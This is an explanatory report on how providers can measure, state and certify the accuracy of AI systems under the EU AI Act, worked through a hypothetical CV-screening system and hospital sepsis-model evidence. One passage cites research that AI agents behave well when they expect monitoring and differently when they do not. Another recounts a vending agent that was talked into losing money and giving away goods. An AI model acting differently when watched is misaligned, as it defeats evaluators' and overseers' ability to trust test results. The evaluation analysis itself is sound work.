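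Researchers disagree about whether newer and larger models are more consistent. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times per task. The models worked as agents, carrying out tasks in several steps with tools such as a web browser. The researchers scored consistency by averaging (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeeded. A task that always succeeds or always fails counts as 1, and one that succeeds half the time counts as 0. (The screening company's system would score 0.86 and the competitor's 1.) Consistency was low for every model, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Pinhanez and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that inconsistency is mostly a problem of small models.

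The tasks may explain the difference. The models in the study by Pinhanez and colleagues answered multiple-choice questions, whereas an agent can reach its goal in many ways, and Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more of them available. A screening system that answers yes or no is closer to the multiple-choice test, unless it reasons at length first. The provider can't infer the system's disagreement rate from the model's size, so it has to measure the rate.

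### Splitting the variance

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the two systems, each with an accuracy of 0.89, have the same variance of 0.89 × 0.11 = 0.0979. They differ in how this total divides into the variance between cases and the average variance within them. Romanou and colleagues used the same split to measure brittleness, but here the variation within a case comes from repeated runs instead of rewordings.

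The variance within a case is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for a borderline application and zero for the others, so the average is 0.15 × 0.24 = 0.036. The variance between cases arises because some applications are harder for the system than others:

0.80 × (1 − 0.89)² + 0.15 × (0.6 − 0.89)² + 0.05 × (0 − 0.89)² = 0.0619

About 63% of the screening system's variance is therefore between cases and 37% within them, while all of the competitor's is between cases. The within-case variance (0.036 for the screening system) is always half the disagreement rate (0.072), so a company can estimate the split from two runs per case.

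In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) calls the two parts data noise and prediction noise, and measures them on many public tests. The models' chances of success on individual questions tended to follow a U-shaped curve, because the models got most questions either right nearly every time or wrong nearly every time. For a single model, the curve Wang fitted implies an even split between the two parts. At 89% accuracy, that would mean a disagreement rate of 9.8%, so the 7.2% in the example is not extreme. However, Wang's tests covered subjects such as mathematics and programming, and a hiring product might behave differently.

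In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) advises against lowering the temperature just to steady the score by removing within-case variance. Suppose a model's chances of answering a set of true-or-false questions correctly are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The variance is then 1/12 between questions and 1/6 within them, or 1/4 in total. At temperature zero, the model always gets the questions above one half right and the rest wrong. The total variance is still 1/4, but it is now all between questions, so repeated runs can't reduce it. Lowering the temperature can also change the average score, though it doesn't in this example.

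### How precisely the company knows the 89%

The 500 applications are a sample, and another 500 would have given a somewhat different score. If the company runs n cases K times each, the standard error, the typical distance between the measured average and the true one, is:

standard error = √(between-case variance / n + within-case variance / (n × K))

The average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors is a 95% confidence interval. For one run of 500 cases, the standard error is √(0.0979 / 500), or 1.4 percentage points, and the interval is 89% ± 2.7 points.

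That interval is for the system's accuracy on applications like the 500, most of which nobody has written yet. The company could also estimate accuracy on these particular 500, where only the run-to-run variation matters. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026) calls the first quantity generalized accuracy and the second benchmark accuracy.

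| Runs per case | Interval for similar applications | Interval for the same 500 applications |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±2.7 points | ±1.7 points |
| 5 | ±2.3 points | ±0.7 points |
| 10 | ±2.2 points | ±0.5 points |
| Endless | ±2.2 points | 0 |

Article 13 of the AI Act requires the accuracy "which can be expected", so the provider needs the middle column. Wang criticises some published tests for basing their error bars only on the spread between reruns, which corresponds to the right-hand column. The competitor's system scores exactly 89% on every rerun, so such an error bar would have no width, although the system could easily score two percentage points less on another 500 applications.

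#### Why ten runs of 500 cases are not 5,000 tests

If the company runs its test ten times, it has 5,000 results. Treating them as independent would give an interval of ±0.9 points, less than half the correct ±2.2. That interval is too narrow because results for the same application resemble each other. If the system has wrongly rejected a nurse nine times, a tenth rejection adds almost no information about how it will treat other applicants.

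Survey statisticians have long had a formula for this, the design effect, which Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, applies to tests of language models:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of results per group, and ρ (rho) is the share of the variance that lies between groups. For the screening test, each application is a group of ten results and ρ is 0.0619 / 0.0979 = 0.63, so the design effect is 6.7. The 5,000 results therefore give about as much precision as 5,000 / 6.7, or roughly 750, different applications tested once. More runs per application could raise that number only to about 790. The company would do better to collect another 500 applications, since testing 1,000 applications once each would give a margin of error of ±1.9 points.

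*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) demonstrates the mistake of pooling repeated runs, using simulated results for 20 tasks with 20 runs each. The correct standard error was 7.3 points. Pooling all 400 results gave 2.5 points, about 2.9 times too small, and adding more runs of the same 20 tasks shrank this figure further.

Repeated runs are still worthwhile because the disagreement rate can't be measured from a single run. They are also more useful for comparing two systems on the same cases. Similar models tend to find the same questions hard, so taking the difference between their scores cancels much of the between-case variance. Wang found that most of the remaining variance usually came from run-to-run variation, which averaging over runs reduces.

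#### Applications that resemble each other

The ±2.7-point interval also assumes that the 500 applications are independent. They may not be if many are for the same job, since an ambiguous requirement in one advertisement could cause errors across many of its applications. Suppose the 500 came from 25 advertisements with 20 applicants each, and 5% of the variance lay between advertisements. The design effect would be 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, and the interval would widen to ±3.8 points.

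Scores on real tests can vary much more when questions are related. Qiu drew 100 mathematics problems from a collection in which each template supplies many near-identical problems. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten problems each. Miller reports that accounting for groups of related questions made the standard error on one reading test about three times larger.

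The usual corrections estimate the similarity within groups from the test data, so they need a reasonable number of groups. Qiu found that one such correction produced intervals that never contained the true score when all the tasks came from a single source. Estimating ρ from earlier results worked far better. The screening company could do the same with past tests, but taking the test's applications from many advertisements would be safer.

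### Adding the employers' wordings

At first the company used only its own wording of the job requirements. When 20 recruiters rewrote them, accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.9 points across the wordings, mainly because one recruiter wrote a long sentence that gave an accuracy of only 78%. If listing that recruiter's requirements one per line raised the accuracy to about 90%, the standard deviation would fall to 1.7 points. Suppose the company then recommends this format to all its customers, and accuracy averages 89% across wordings, with a standard deviation of 2 points.

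To include this in the calculation, the company can treat wording as a random effect. In other words, it treats the 20 recruiters as a random sample of all the recruiters who might use the system, each of whose wordings raises or lowers accuracy by some amount. If it runs all 500 applications five times with each wording, three things contribute to the squared standard error of the average:

| Source of uncertainty | Calculation | Contribution |
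|---|---|---|
| The choice of 500 applications | 0.0619 / 500 | 0.000124 |
| The choice of 20 wordings | 0.02² / 20 | 0.000020 |
| Run-to-run variation | 0.036 / (500 × 20 × 5) | 0.000001 |

The total is 0.000145 and its square root is about 0.012, or 1.2 percentage points, so the company knows the average accuracy to about ±2.4 points. If it had tested one randomly chosen wording in a single run, it would know the average across wordings only to ±4.8 points.

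A new employer will not use an average wording, though. It will write its own, which may be better or worse than most. To predict the accuracy that this employer will get, the company has to add the full variance of one wording (0.02² = 0.0004) to the uncertainty about the average:

√(0.000145 + 0.0004) = 2.3 points, or ±4.6 points at 95%

The new employer's accuracy may therefore lie anywhere from about 84% to 94%.

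The ±2.4 is a confidence interval and the ±4.6 a prediction interval. If the company repeated the whole exercise many times with new applications and new recruiters, about 95% of its confidence intervals would contain the true average. The prediction interval, not the confidence interval, is meant to contain the accuracy that 95% of employers will get. With 200 recruiters instead of 20, the confidence interval would shrink to ±2.2 points, but the prediction interval would only shrink to ±4.5, because accuracy would still vary just as much with each recruiter's wording.

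Even the prediction interval describes only an employer's long-run accuracy. If the employer checks the system's answers to its first 100 applications, the result will also vary with who happened to apply. The range for 100 applications is about ±7.7 percentage points, so a small employer could see an accuracy of 82% when nothing is wrong.

#### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation assumes that case and wording do not interact, so a wording that lowers accuracy lowers it equally for every application. As with PromptEval, a wording that lowers accuracy only for certain requirements breaks this assumption. Over 500 varied applications, many such effects cancel out, so the assumption has a limited effect on the overall figures, but it could be badly misleading for an employer that hires only nurses.

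The assumption also can't be literally true, because no wording can improve the system's results on an application it already gets right every time. Generalized linear mixed models, which Keller and colleagues recommend, avoid this problem. Instead of adding percentages, they can use a formula like PromptEval's, in which a probability can approach 100% but never exceed it. In tests of 22 language models, this method gave narrower intervals than simpler methods. It needs more assumptions, although NIST notes that evaluators can check some of them against the data. A company without a statistician may reasonably prefer the simple formulas and accept slightly wider intervals.

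The standard deviation of 2 points is an estimate from 20 wordings. The true value could plausibly be anything from 1.5 to 2.9 points, and at 2.9 the prediction interval would be ±6.2 points. The calculation also assumes that the effects of wordings follow a bell curve. A score of 78% would be almost impossible on that curve, but one recruiter in 20 got that score before the company recommended a format. Employers who ignore the recommendation could get scores well outside the interval, so the company should report the worst result it found as well as the interval.

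### Repeatability and reproducibility

Measurement science has long distinguished between these kinds of variation. Repeatability is how closely results agree when someone measures the same thing again within a short time, using the same method and equipment under the same conditions. Reproducibility is how closely they agree when conditions change, for example when another laboratory measures the same thing. If a kitchen scale shows 500 grams every time it weighs the same bag of flour, its repeatability is perfect, but if another scale of the same model shows 520 grams for that bag, reproducibility is poor.

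For the screening system, rerunning an unchanged prompt tests repeatability. Changing the recruiter's wording and changing the hardware test different kinds of reproducibility, so a provider that reports reproducibility has to name the conditions it changed. Someone who calls a system's results "reproducible" may mean only that the same computer gave the same answers twice.

Both kinds of variation can be expressed as standard deviations of the score on the 500 applications. For repeated runs with one wording, the standard deviation is √(0.036 / 500), or 0.85 points. With a different recruiter's wording each time, it is √(0.85² + 2²), or 2.2 points. The difference between two scores has a standard deviation √2 times that of a single score. Two runs with the same wording should therefore differ by less than 2.4 points (12 applications) 95% of the time, and two runs with different recruiters'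 wordings by less than about 6 points.

An authority that repeats the company's test can use these limits. If the system scored 89% in the company's test and scores 87% in the authority's test with the same prompt, the difference is within the normal range. A score of 85% would suggest that the system or the test conditions had changed.

Measured variation for agents is similar or somewhat larger. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several programming agents ten times each on 500 tasks. An agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and setting the temperature to zero didn't remove the gap. By comparison, ten runs of the screening test would typically span about 2.6 points. Bjarnason and colleagues warn that an improvement of two or three points reported from a single run may be due to chance.

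### Succeeding at least once and succeeding every time

Reports on agents often give two further figures for k attempts at the same task: pass@k, the probability that at least one attempt succeeds, and pass^k, the probability that all of them do. As k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls.

| Attempts (k) | At least one right | All right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.0% | 89.0% |
| 2 | 92.6% | 85.4% |
| 5 | 94.8% | 81.2% |
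| 20 | 95.0% | 80.0% |

With more attempts, the first figure approaches 95%, the share of applications that the screening system gets right at least some of the time, and the second approaches 80%, the share that it always gets right.

The gap is much wider for agents doing long tasks. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, with 20 attempts per task. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of single attempts and in all 20 attempts on 47.5% of tasks. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in 52% of single attempts, at least once on 89% of tasks, and in all 20 attempts on only 11% of tasks. A seller could truthfully give any of these three figures as Qwen's success rate.

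The figure for at least one success is useful only if someone can recognise the success. A programmer can let an agent try five times and keep the version that passes an automatic check. A recruiter who gets three yeses and two noes has no such check to show which answers are right, so the screening company shouldn't present 95% as accuracy. The recruiter could follow the majority of five runs, which would be right for 68% of the borderline applications instead of 60% and would raise overall accuracy from 89% to 90.2%. This removes six errors per 500 applications but takes five times as much computation. It helps only because the model is more likely to be right than wrong on each borderline application. If its probability of being right were 0.4, following the majority would make the results worse.

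The figure for success on every attempt matters most when nobody checks the output. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable without supervision. The screening system falls between these two cases, because recruiters can overrule its answers but may not read every rejected application.

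Estimating these figures from a limited number of runs requires some care. Suppose the system got an application right in c of n runs. The obvious estimate of its chance of being right k times in a row is (c/n)^k, but this is too high on average. For a borderline application run ten times, it averages 13% when k is 5, while the true value is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. An unbiased method counts how many of the possible sets of k runs contain only right answers:

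estimate = (number of ways to choose k of the c right runs) / (number of ways to choose k of all n runs)

If six of ten runs were correct, 6 of the 252 possible sets of five runs are entirely correct, so the estimate for that application is 2.4%. The company then averages the estimates over all 500 applications. Individual estimates can be far off in either direction, but the errors tend to cancel in the average.

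*Bank-World* (2026), a test of agents on banking tasks, adds that the result is a probability for future attempts only if the attempts are independent and the system's configuration stays fixed. If the company's software returned stored answers, for example, the attempts would not be independent.

### Failures that never appeared in the test

An average is not enough to describe some serious failures. Suppose the screening company wants to know how often its written explanations mention an applicant's age as a reason for rejection. It checks the explanations for 300 independent applications and finds none that do. The usual formula gives a rate of 0% with a standard error of zero, which would mean the company could be certain that this never happens.

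A better approach is to ask how high the true rate could be without making the result surprising. If the rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 cases is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which equals 5% when p is about 1%. The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is close to 3/n for any reasonably large number of cases n. A rate of 1% would still mean 50 such explanations for an employer with 5,000 applicants. To support a claim of less than 0.1%, the company would need about 3,000 cases without a failure. If it found a single failure in the 300, the upper limit would rise to about 1.6%.

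Only independent cases count towards n. Running 30 applications ten times each also produces 300 explanations, but if the system mentions age only when a CV gives a date of birth, and none of the 30 CVs does, the extra runs will never reveal the problem. As with any figure from the test, the cases must also resemble those in actual use.

The standard formula, which Miller recommends, can understate uncertainty on small tests, and a zero standard error is an extreme example. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, object to using the formula on tests with fewer than a few hundred cases. It relies on the central limit theorem, according to which averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell curve. In simulations with 100 cases, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and even less often on smaller tests. The bootstrap, a popular alternative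 that recalculates the score on many random resamples of the test, also produced intervals that were too narrow.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, a formula from 1927 that common statistics software includes, or a simple Bayesian calculation. If the system gets 20 out of 20 applications right, the standard interval is 100% ± 0, whereas the Wilson interval is 84% to 100%. For 445 out of 500, the standard interval is 86.3% to 91.7% and the Wilson interval is 86.0% to 91.5%. The choice of method therefore makes little difference to the interval for the screening company's overall accuracy, but it matters for any figure based on a small part of the test, such as the accuracy for one occupation with only 20 applicants.

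## When conditions of use differ from the test

The screening company knows its system's accuracy to within about 2.7 percentage points, provided that future applications resemble the 500 in the test, but an employer may receive quite different ones. Distribution shift is any difference between the inputs or conditions in the test and those in actual use. The confidence interval does not account for it. The prediction interval, from 84% to 94%, accounts for a new employer's wording but is valid only if the mix of applicants stays the same.

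### What can change

Statisticians classify shifts by what changes and what stays the same.

| What changes | Usual name | Example | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| The applicants | Covariate shift | More of them have foreign diplomas | The correct answer for any given application |
| The share who qualify | Label shift | A widely shared advertisement attracts many people without a licence | What qualified and unqualified applications look like |
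| The meaning of "qualified" | Concept shift | A new law makes nurses renew their licence every five years | The applications |
| The way people use the tool | None in general use | Recruiters paste in a summary instead of the full CV | The applicants and the requirements |

The effect of label shift can be calculated from the system's accuracy on each group. In its first run, the system was right about 95% of the qualified applicants and 70% of the unqualified ones. Because 80% of the applicants in the test were qualified, its overall accuracy was 90%. If only half of an employer's applicants are qualified, the same two rates give an overall accuracy of 82.5%. The share of "yes" answers that are wrong rises from 7% to 24%, while the share of "no" answers that are wrong falls from 22% to about 7%. A recruiter at this employer should therefore have less confidence in a "yes" than the test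 results suggest, and more in a "no".

Concept shift can lower a system's score even if its answers stay the same. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. American institutions define sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in several ways. The researchers compared one model's risk scores for 198,494 hospital visits with three of these definitions. They measured the AUC, the probability that a model gives a random patient with the condition a higher score than a random patient without it (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The AUC was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on the definition.

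Several kinds of shift can occur together. An employer that starts recruiting abroad gets different applicants, probably a different share who qualify, and new questions about which diplomas count.

### One employer's expected accuracy

Of the 500 test applications, 380 describe domestic careers, and the system is right on 95% of these. The other 120 rely on foreign qualifications, and it is right on 70%. (By coincidence, these are the same percentages as for qualified and unqualified applicants, but they divide the applications differently.) Together they give the average from the test:

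0.76 × 0.95 + 0.24 × 0.70 = 0.89

Now consider an employer whose applicants are 40% domestic and 60% foreign:

0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.80

This employer can expect an accuracy of 80%, which is below even the prediction interval. Nothing about the model or the prompt has changed.

The 80% is less certain than the 89%. The 70% is based on only 120 applications, so its margin of error is about ±8 points, compared with ±2 for the 95%. Weighted by the employer's shares, these margins combine to about ±5 points for the 80%.

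The calculation assumes that the system will be as accurate on each type of application at the employer as it was in the test. That assumption can fail if a type includes groups on which the system's accuracy differs. Suppose 80 of the 120 foreign applications came from neighbouring countries, and the system was right on 80% of them, while the other 40 came from farther away and it was right on half. The average is still 70%. But if all of the employer's foreign applicants come from farther away, the system's expected accuracy is 68%, well below the 75% to 85% that the company had calculated.

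### Evidence from hospitals

Epic Systems, a company whose software manages patient records, sells a model that continually scores patients' risk of sepsis. It isn't a language model, but the gap between the vendor's figures and later results is one of the best documented. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the first version. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reports 0.63 for 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model raised alerts in 18% of all hospitalisations and still missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.

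The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to differences in how the model was tested, rather than to unusual patients at Michigan. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when clinicians acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to the one used by US health authorities, and discarded scores from after clinicians had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. Much of the gap may therefore come from the different definitions of sepsis, and from testing whether the model could warn clinicians before they noticed the problem themselves.

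Results also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than random guessing, to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* reports an average AUC of 0.65 across three studies covering more than 900,000 cases, and attributes 99.7% of the variation in results to something other than chance.

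The second version of Epic's sepsis model is better, partly because each hospital system trains it on its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. For each health system, they calculated the alert threshold (on a scale from 0 to 100) at which the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

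| Health system | Patients with sepsis | AUC | Alert threshold | Share of alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

Epic's own tests of this version at three sites gave AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86. Two of the four health systems did better than that, so a shift in conditions can raise performance as well as lower it. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught far fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct than at Oregon or Emory because so few of its patients had sepsis.

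All these figures exclude patients who developed sepsis within the first hour, before a blood count was available. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the system. Wong and colleagues recommend that every institution test the model on its own patients.

### Accurate models, inaccurate users

The clearest recent evidence for language models concerns how people use them. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written descriptions of medical problems and asked them which conditions might be responsible and what the patient should do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

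When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases. Participants who used the models did so in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about the same as the control group.

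Participants and models both left out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers studied closely, the participant's first message omitted important details, and the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of all conversations. Participants then had trouble choosing among the suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and the conditions on participants' final lists were correct only slightly more often.

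Two cheaper tests failed to predict these results. On medical exam questions about the same conditions, the models sometimes scored above 80% where their users scored below 20%. When the researchers had a language model play the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, and they did badly on different scenarios from real people. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues give a general reason for such failures: machine-learning researchers mostly design tests to compare models, whereas a high-risk system needs to be tested in the setting where people will use it.

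The three models date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical tests but are unsure whether their users would benefit. The CV-screening system avoids most of this problem, because it reads the applicant's documents directly. If the company added a chat window in which recruiters described candidates in their own words, a test on complete CVs would no longer be a good guide to its accuracy.

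### Tests the model has seen or can recognise

A test may also be unrepresentative because the model has already seen it. Developers train language models on huge amounts of public text, which can include published test questions and their answers. A high score may then come partly from memorised answers, which don't help with new cases. Bean and colleagues wrote their ten scenarios from scratch to avoid direct overlap with the training data.

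The screening company's 500 applications have never been public, so the upstream model probably hasn't seen them. But tuning the prompt on those applications has a similar effect to training the model on them, so the company needs to keep some out of development. To check for leaks, it could compare the system's score on old cases with its score on cases written after the model's training ended, although a lower score on the new cases might only mean they are harder.

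A model may also recognise that it is in a test, even if the questions are new. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) cites research indicating that AI agents can appear to follow instructions when they expect to be monitored and behave differently when they don't. Testing more cases can't solve this problem, because every estimate in a test report assumes that the system would treat a case the same way in actual use. If it doesn't, a test of 5,000 cases will measure its behaviour under test very precisely but may still give the wrong figure for actual use.

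This risk is probably smaller for a system that answers yes or no about real past applications than for an agent with many possible actions. The company can reduce it further by sending test applications through the same software as live ones, in the same format and without labels such as "test applicant".

### What each method assumes

#### Subgroup tests and reweighting

The calculation for the employer with 60% foreign applicants was a simple form of reweighting. Each test result gets a weight equal to the share of that type of application in actual use divided by its share in the test. A foreign application counts 0.60 / 0.24 = 2.5 times, and a domestic one 0.40 / 0.76, or about 0.53 times. If many characteristics matter at once, the company can train a small program to distinguish the employer's applications from those in the test, and use its output to calculate a weight for each test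 application. The company doesn't need to know which of the employer's applicants are really qualified, so this takes much less work than a new test.

Reweighting works only if the system's chance of being right on a given type of application is the same in use as in the test, so it cannot correct for concept shift. It also requires every type of application that occurs in use to appear in the test. If an employer hires ship's engineers and the test included no applications for that job, there are no results to reweight.

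Subgroup results can also show that a good average depends on easy cases. For one definition of sepsis, Dutta and colleagues found an AUC of 0.89 overall but only 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. Two-thirds of all visits were by people the emergency department had sent home, and hardly any of them had sepsis. The overall figure would mislead a hospital that wanted the model mainly for admitted patients.

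#### Stress tests

In a stress test, the company deliberately makes the inputs harder, for example by removing a page from each CV or changing the date format. According to *Lost in Vagueness*, testers can alter text at the level of characters, words or sentences. The method depends on the company thinking of the right disturbances.

A stress test measures how much a condition reduces performance, but not how often that condition occurs in use. Suppose accuracy is ten points lower on two-column CVs. Overall accuracy then falls by one point for an employer that receives one such CV in ten, and by ten points for an employer whose online form produces only two-column CVs.

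#### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction guarantees that a system's answers will include the correct one at least as often as a rate the company chooses, such as 95% of the time. To do this, the system reports a set of possible answers instead of a single one.

To set up this method, the company needs applications with known answers that it didn't use in development. For each one, it subtracts the probability that the model gave to the correct answer from 1, so a large result means that the model did badly. With 500 applications, it sorts the results and takes the 476th smallest (95% of 501, rounded up). If that value is 0.80, the system will report every answer with a probability of at least 0.20. When "yes" has a probability of 0.90 and "no" has 0.10, it reports only "yes". When they have 0.70 and 0.30, it reports both, and a recruiter decides.

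The guarantee holds because the result for a new application is equally likely to take any of the 501 places in the ranking, so it falls among the first 476 at least 95% of the time. The guarantee also holds for a poor model, but the system then reports both answers more often. The method requires exchangeability, meaning roughly that the new application comes from the same source as the 500.

The 95% is also an average. The sets might contain the correct answer for 98% of domestic applications and 86% of foreign ones. For the employer with 60% foreign applicants, the rate would then be about 91%, so the guarantee would fail.

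The company could calibrate the two groups separately, which would restore the 95% for any mix of them unless the foreign applications themselves changed. It could also reweight the calibration data, but this again relies on the assumptions behind reweighting. Other versions of the method protect against every shift up to a stated size, but they report both answers more often. If the upstream supplier doesn't reveal probabilities, or the model reasons first and then gives almost every answer a probability near 100%, the company could instead use the share of yeses in repeated runs.

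#### Pilots in real conditions

A pilot gives the company results from an actual employer. Dutta and colleagues ran a silent pilot for more than five months, in which the model scored every adult patient every 15 minutes but clinicians didn't see the scores. Such a pilot can't lead anyone to a wrong decision, but the company also can't learn from it how people would react to the system's answers.

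The screening company could ask an employer's recruiters to judge 150 applications without seeing the system's answers, then compare their judgments with those answers. This would measure accuracy to about ±5 points. The sample has to include applications that the system rejected, because otherwise the comparison would miss its wrong rejections.

The AI Act allows such trials before a product goes on sale. *Article 60*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the provider to first submit a testing plan to the national market surveillance authority. If the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, provided national law recognises tacit approval. The trial may last six months and can be extended once by another six.

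Results from a pilot at one employer are informative about other employers only if they resemble the first. If Epic had tested its second model only at MetroHealth, the AUC of 0.92 would have been a poor forecast for Michigan.

### Why no method covers every shift

A system that makes any errors could have an accuracy of zero for some employer. The screening system always gets 25 of the 500 test applications wrong. An employer whose applications were all like those 25 would get only wrong answers. No calculation on the test results can rule out such an employer, because the results contain no information about who will buy the product.

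The company can state a minimum only if it first limits the shift. If at least 90% of an employer's applications come from the same mix as the test, accuracy can't fall below 0.90 × 0.89, or 80%, even if the system gets all the others wrong. If only 40% do, the minimum is 36%. Similarly, a new definition of "qualified" that changes the correct answer for 10% of applications can lower accuracy by at most ten points. (These minimums treat the 89% as exact, so the real ones are slightly lower.)

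This limits what a provider can write under Article 13 about "known and foreseeable circumstances". The provider can give an accuracy figure for circumstances it has measured, such as 70% ± 8 points for foreign qualifications, and can name others without a figure, such as a future change in licensing law. But it can't truthfully promise a minimum accuracy for circumstances that nobody has specified.

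The scope of the accuracy clause is somewhat unclear. In the European Commission's text, it covers "known and foreseeable" circumstances, while the next clause covers any "known or foreseeable" circumstance that may lead to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Read literally, the accuracy clause would allow a provider to leave out a foreseeable drop in accuracy that it hadn't yet confirmed. Relying on that reading would be risky for a recruitment system, because wrongly rejecting people who trained abroad could also put their fundamental rights at risk, and the broader clause would then apply.

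A provider also can't leave a difficult group out of its test and list that group as a circumstance instead. The European Commission's *Article 10* requires test data to be "sufficiently representative" for the intended purpose and to reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting of use as far as that purpose requires. This applies even if the provider trained no model itself. If the company sells its system to employers that recruit across Europe, it has to test the system properly on foreign qualifications or restrict the intended purpose.

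### Does Article 15 suit agents?

All these methods depend on the provider being able to list the cases a system will face and say which answers are right. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that this makes the accuracy rules a poor fit for AI agents. In their view, Article 15 works well for tasks with a fixed standard, such as recognising images or predicting whether borrowers will repay. An agent that allocates housing assistance has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities, so no single decision is clearly correct. They argue that measuring consistency doesn't help, because it usually means measuring how much accuracy or robustness varies over time.

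The difficulty in the housing example would also arise with a program that only recommended a ranking of households to an official, so it isn't specific to agents. Gardhouse and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that other scholars make a similar criticism of AI systems in general. But many agents have tasks with measurable results. Since the Commission treats accuracy as the ability to perform the intended task, a provider could declare how often its agent completes a booking correctly.

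In 2025, Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending business in its offices. Claude lost money, partly by selling metal cubes below cost. A later version with better models and oversight tools did much better there, but at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Profit was a clear measure of success, but good results in one office didn't carry over to another, where different people were trying to exploit the agent.

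Agents make this kind of failure more likely, because their own actions help determine what they face next. Suppose the screening company built an agent that requested missing documents, judged the replies and booked interviews, in ten steps that all had to succeed. If each step succeeded 97% of the time, independently of the others, the whole task would succeed 74% of the time. If a new employer's conditions lowered the rate per step by three points, to 94%, the overall rate would fall by 20 points, to 54%. An early mistake could also lead the agent into situations that the test never included.

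Gardhouse and colleagues consider robustness the Article 15 requirement best suited to agents, but object that the Act treats it mainly as a matter of technical faults, backups and fail-safes. The text is somewhat broader. In the European Commission's version, paragraph 4 covers errors and inconsistencies in the system's environment, "in particular due to their interaction with natural persons or other systems", and says only that robustness measures "may include" backups. This wording could cover customers who talk an agent into giving away a games console. Gardhouse and colleagues accept that the requirement might extend to failures that arise when several agents interact. Their stronger objection is that the Act gives providers little guidance on such failures.

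A provider could still declare an agent's success rate, as long as it specified the tasks, the tools, the permissions and the people who could give the agent instructions. The employer controls several of these. If the employer gave the recruitment agent access to payroll software that wasn't part of the test, the declared rate would no longer describe the system in use.

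## When the underlying model changes or cannot be inspected

A declared accuracy applies only to the version of the system that was tested. The screening company measured its average of 89% with a particular model, prompt and set of servers. If any of these changes, the company needs a new test to know how accurate the system now is. The company controls its own prompt, but its supplier can change the model without announcing it.

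### What can change behind one name

A supplier can put a newer model behind the same name, or retire a version so that customers have to move to another. It can also leave the model alone and change the software around it. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) lists parts that can change in this way, including safety filters, the system prompt (standing instructions added to every request), the rules for routing requests, and the computing power spent on each answer. If the supplier tightened a safety filter so that it blocked any request to assess a person with a disability, the screening system would return neither a yes nor a no for a CV that mentioned a disability.

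Some changes are mistakes. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites routing errors that affected up to 16% of requests and a fault that inserted stray characters into answers. In 2025, the chatbot Grok ran on the social network X with an altered system prompt on three occasions. Its maker, xAI, blamed two of them on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

### Pinned versions and moving names

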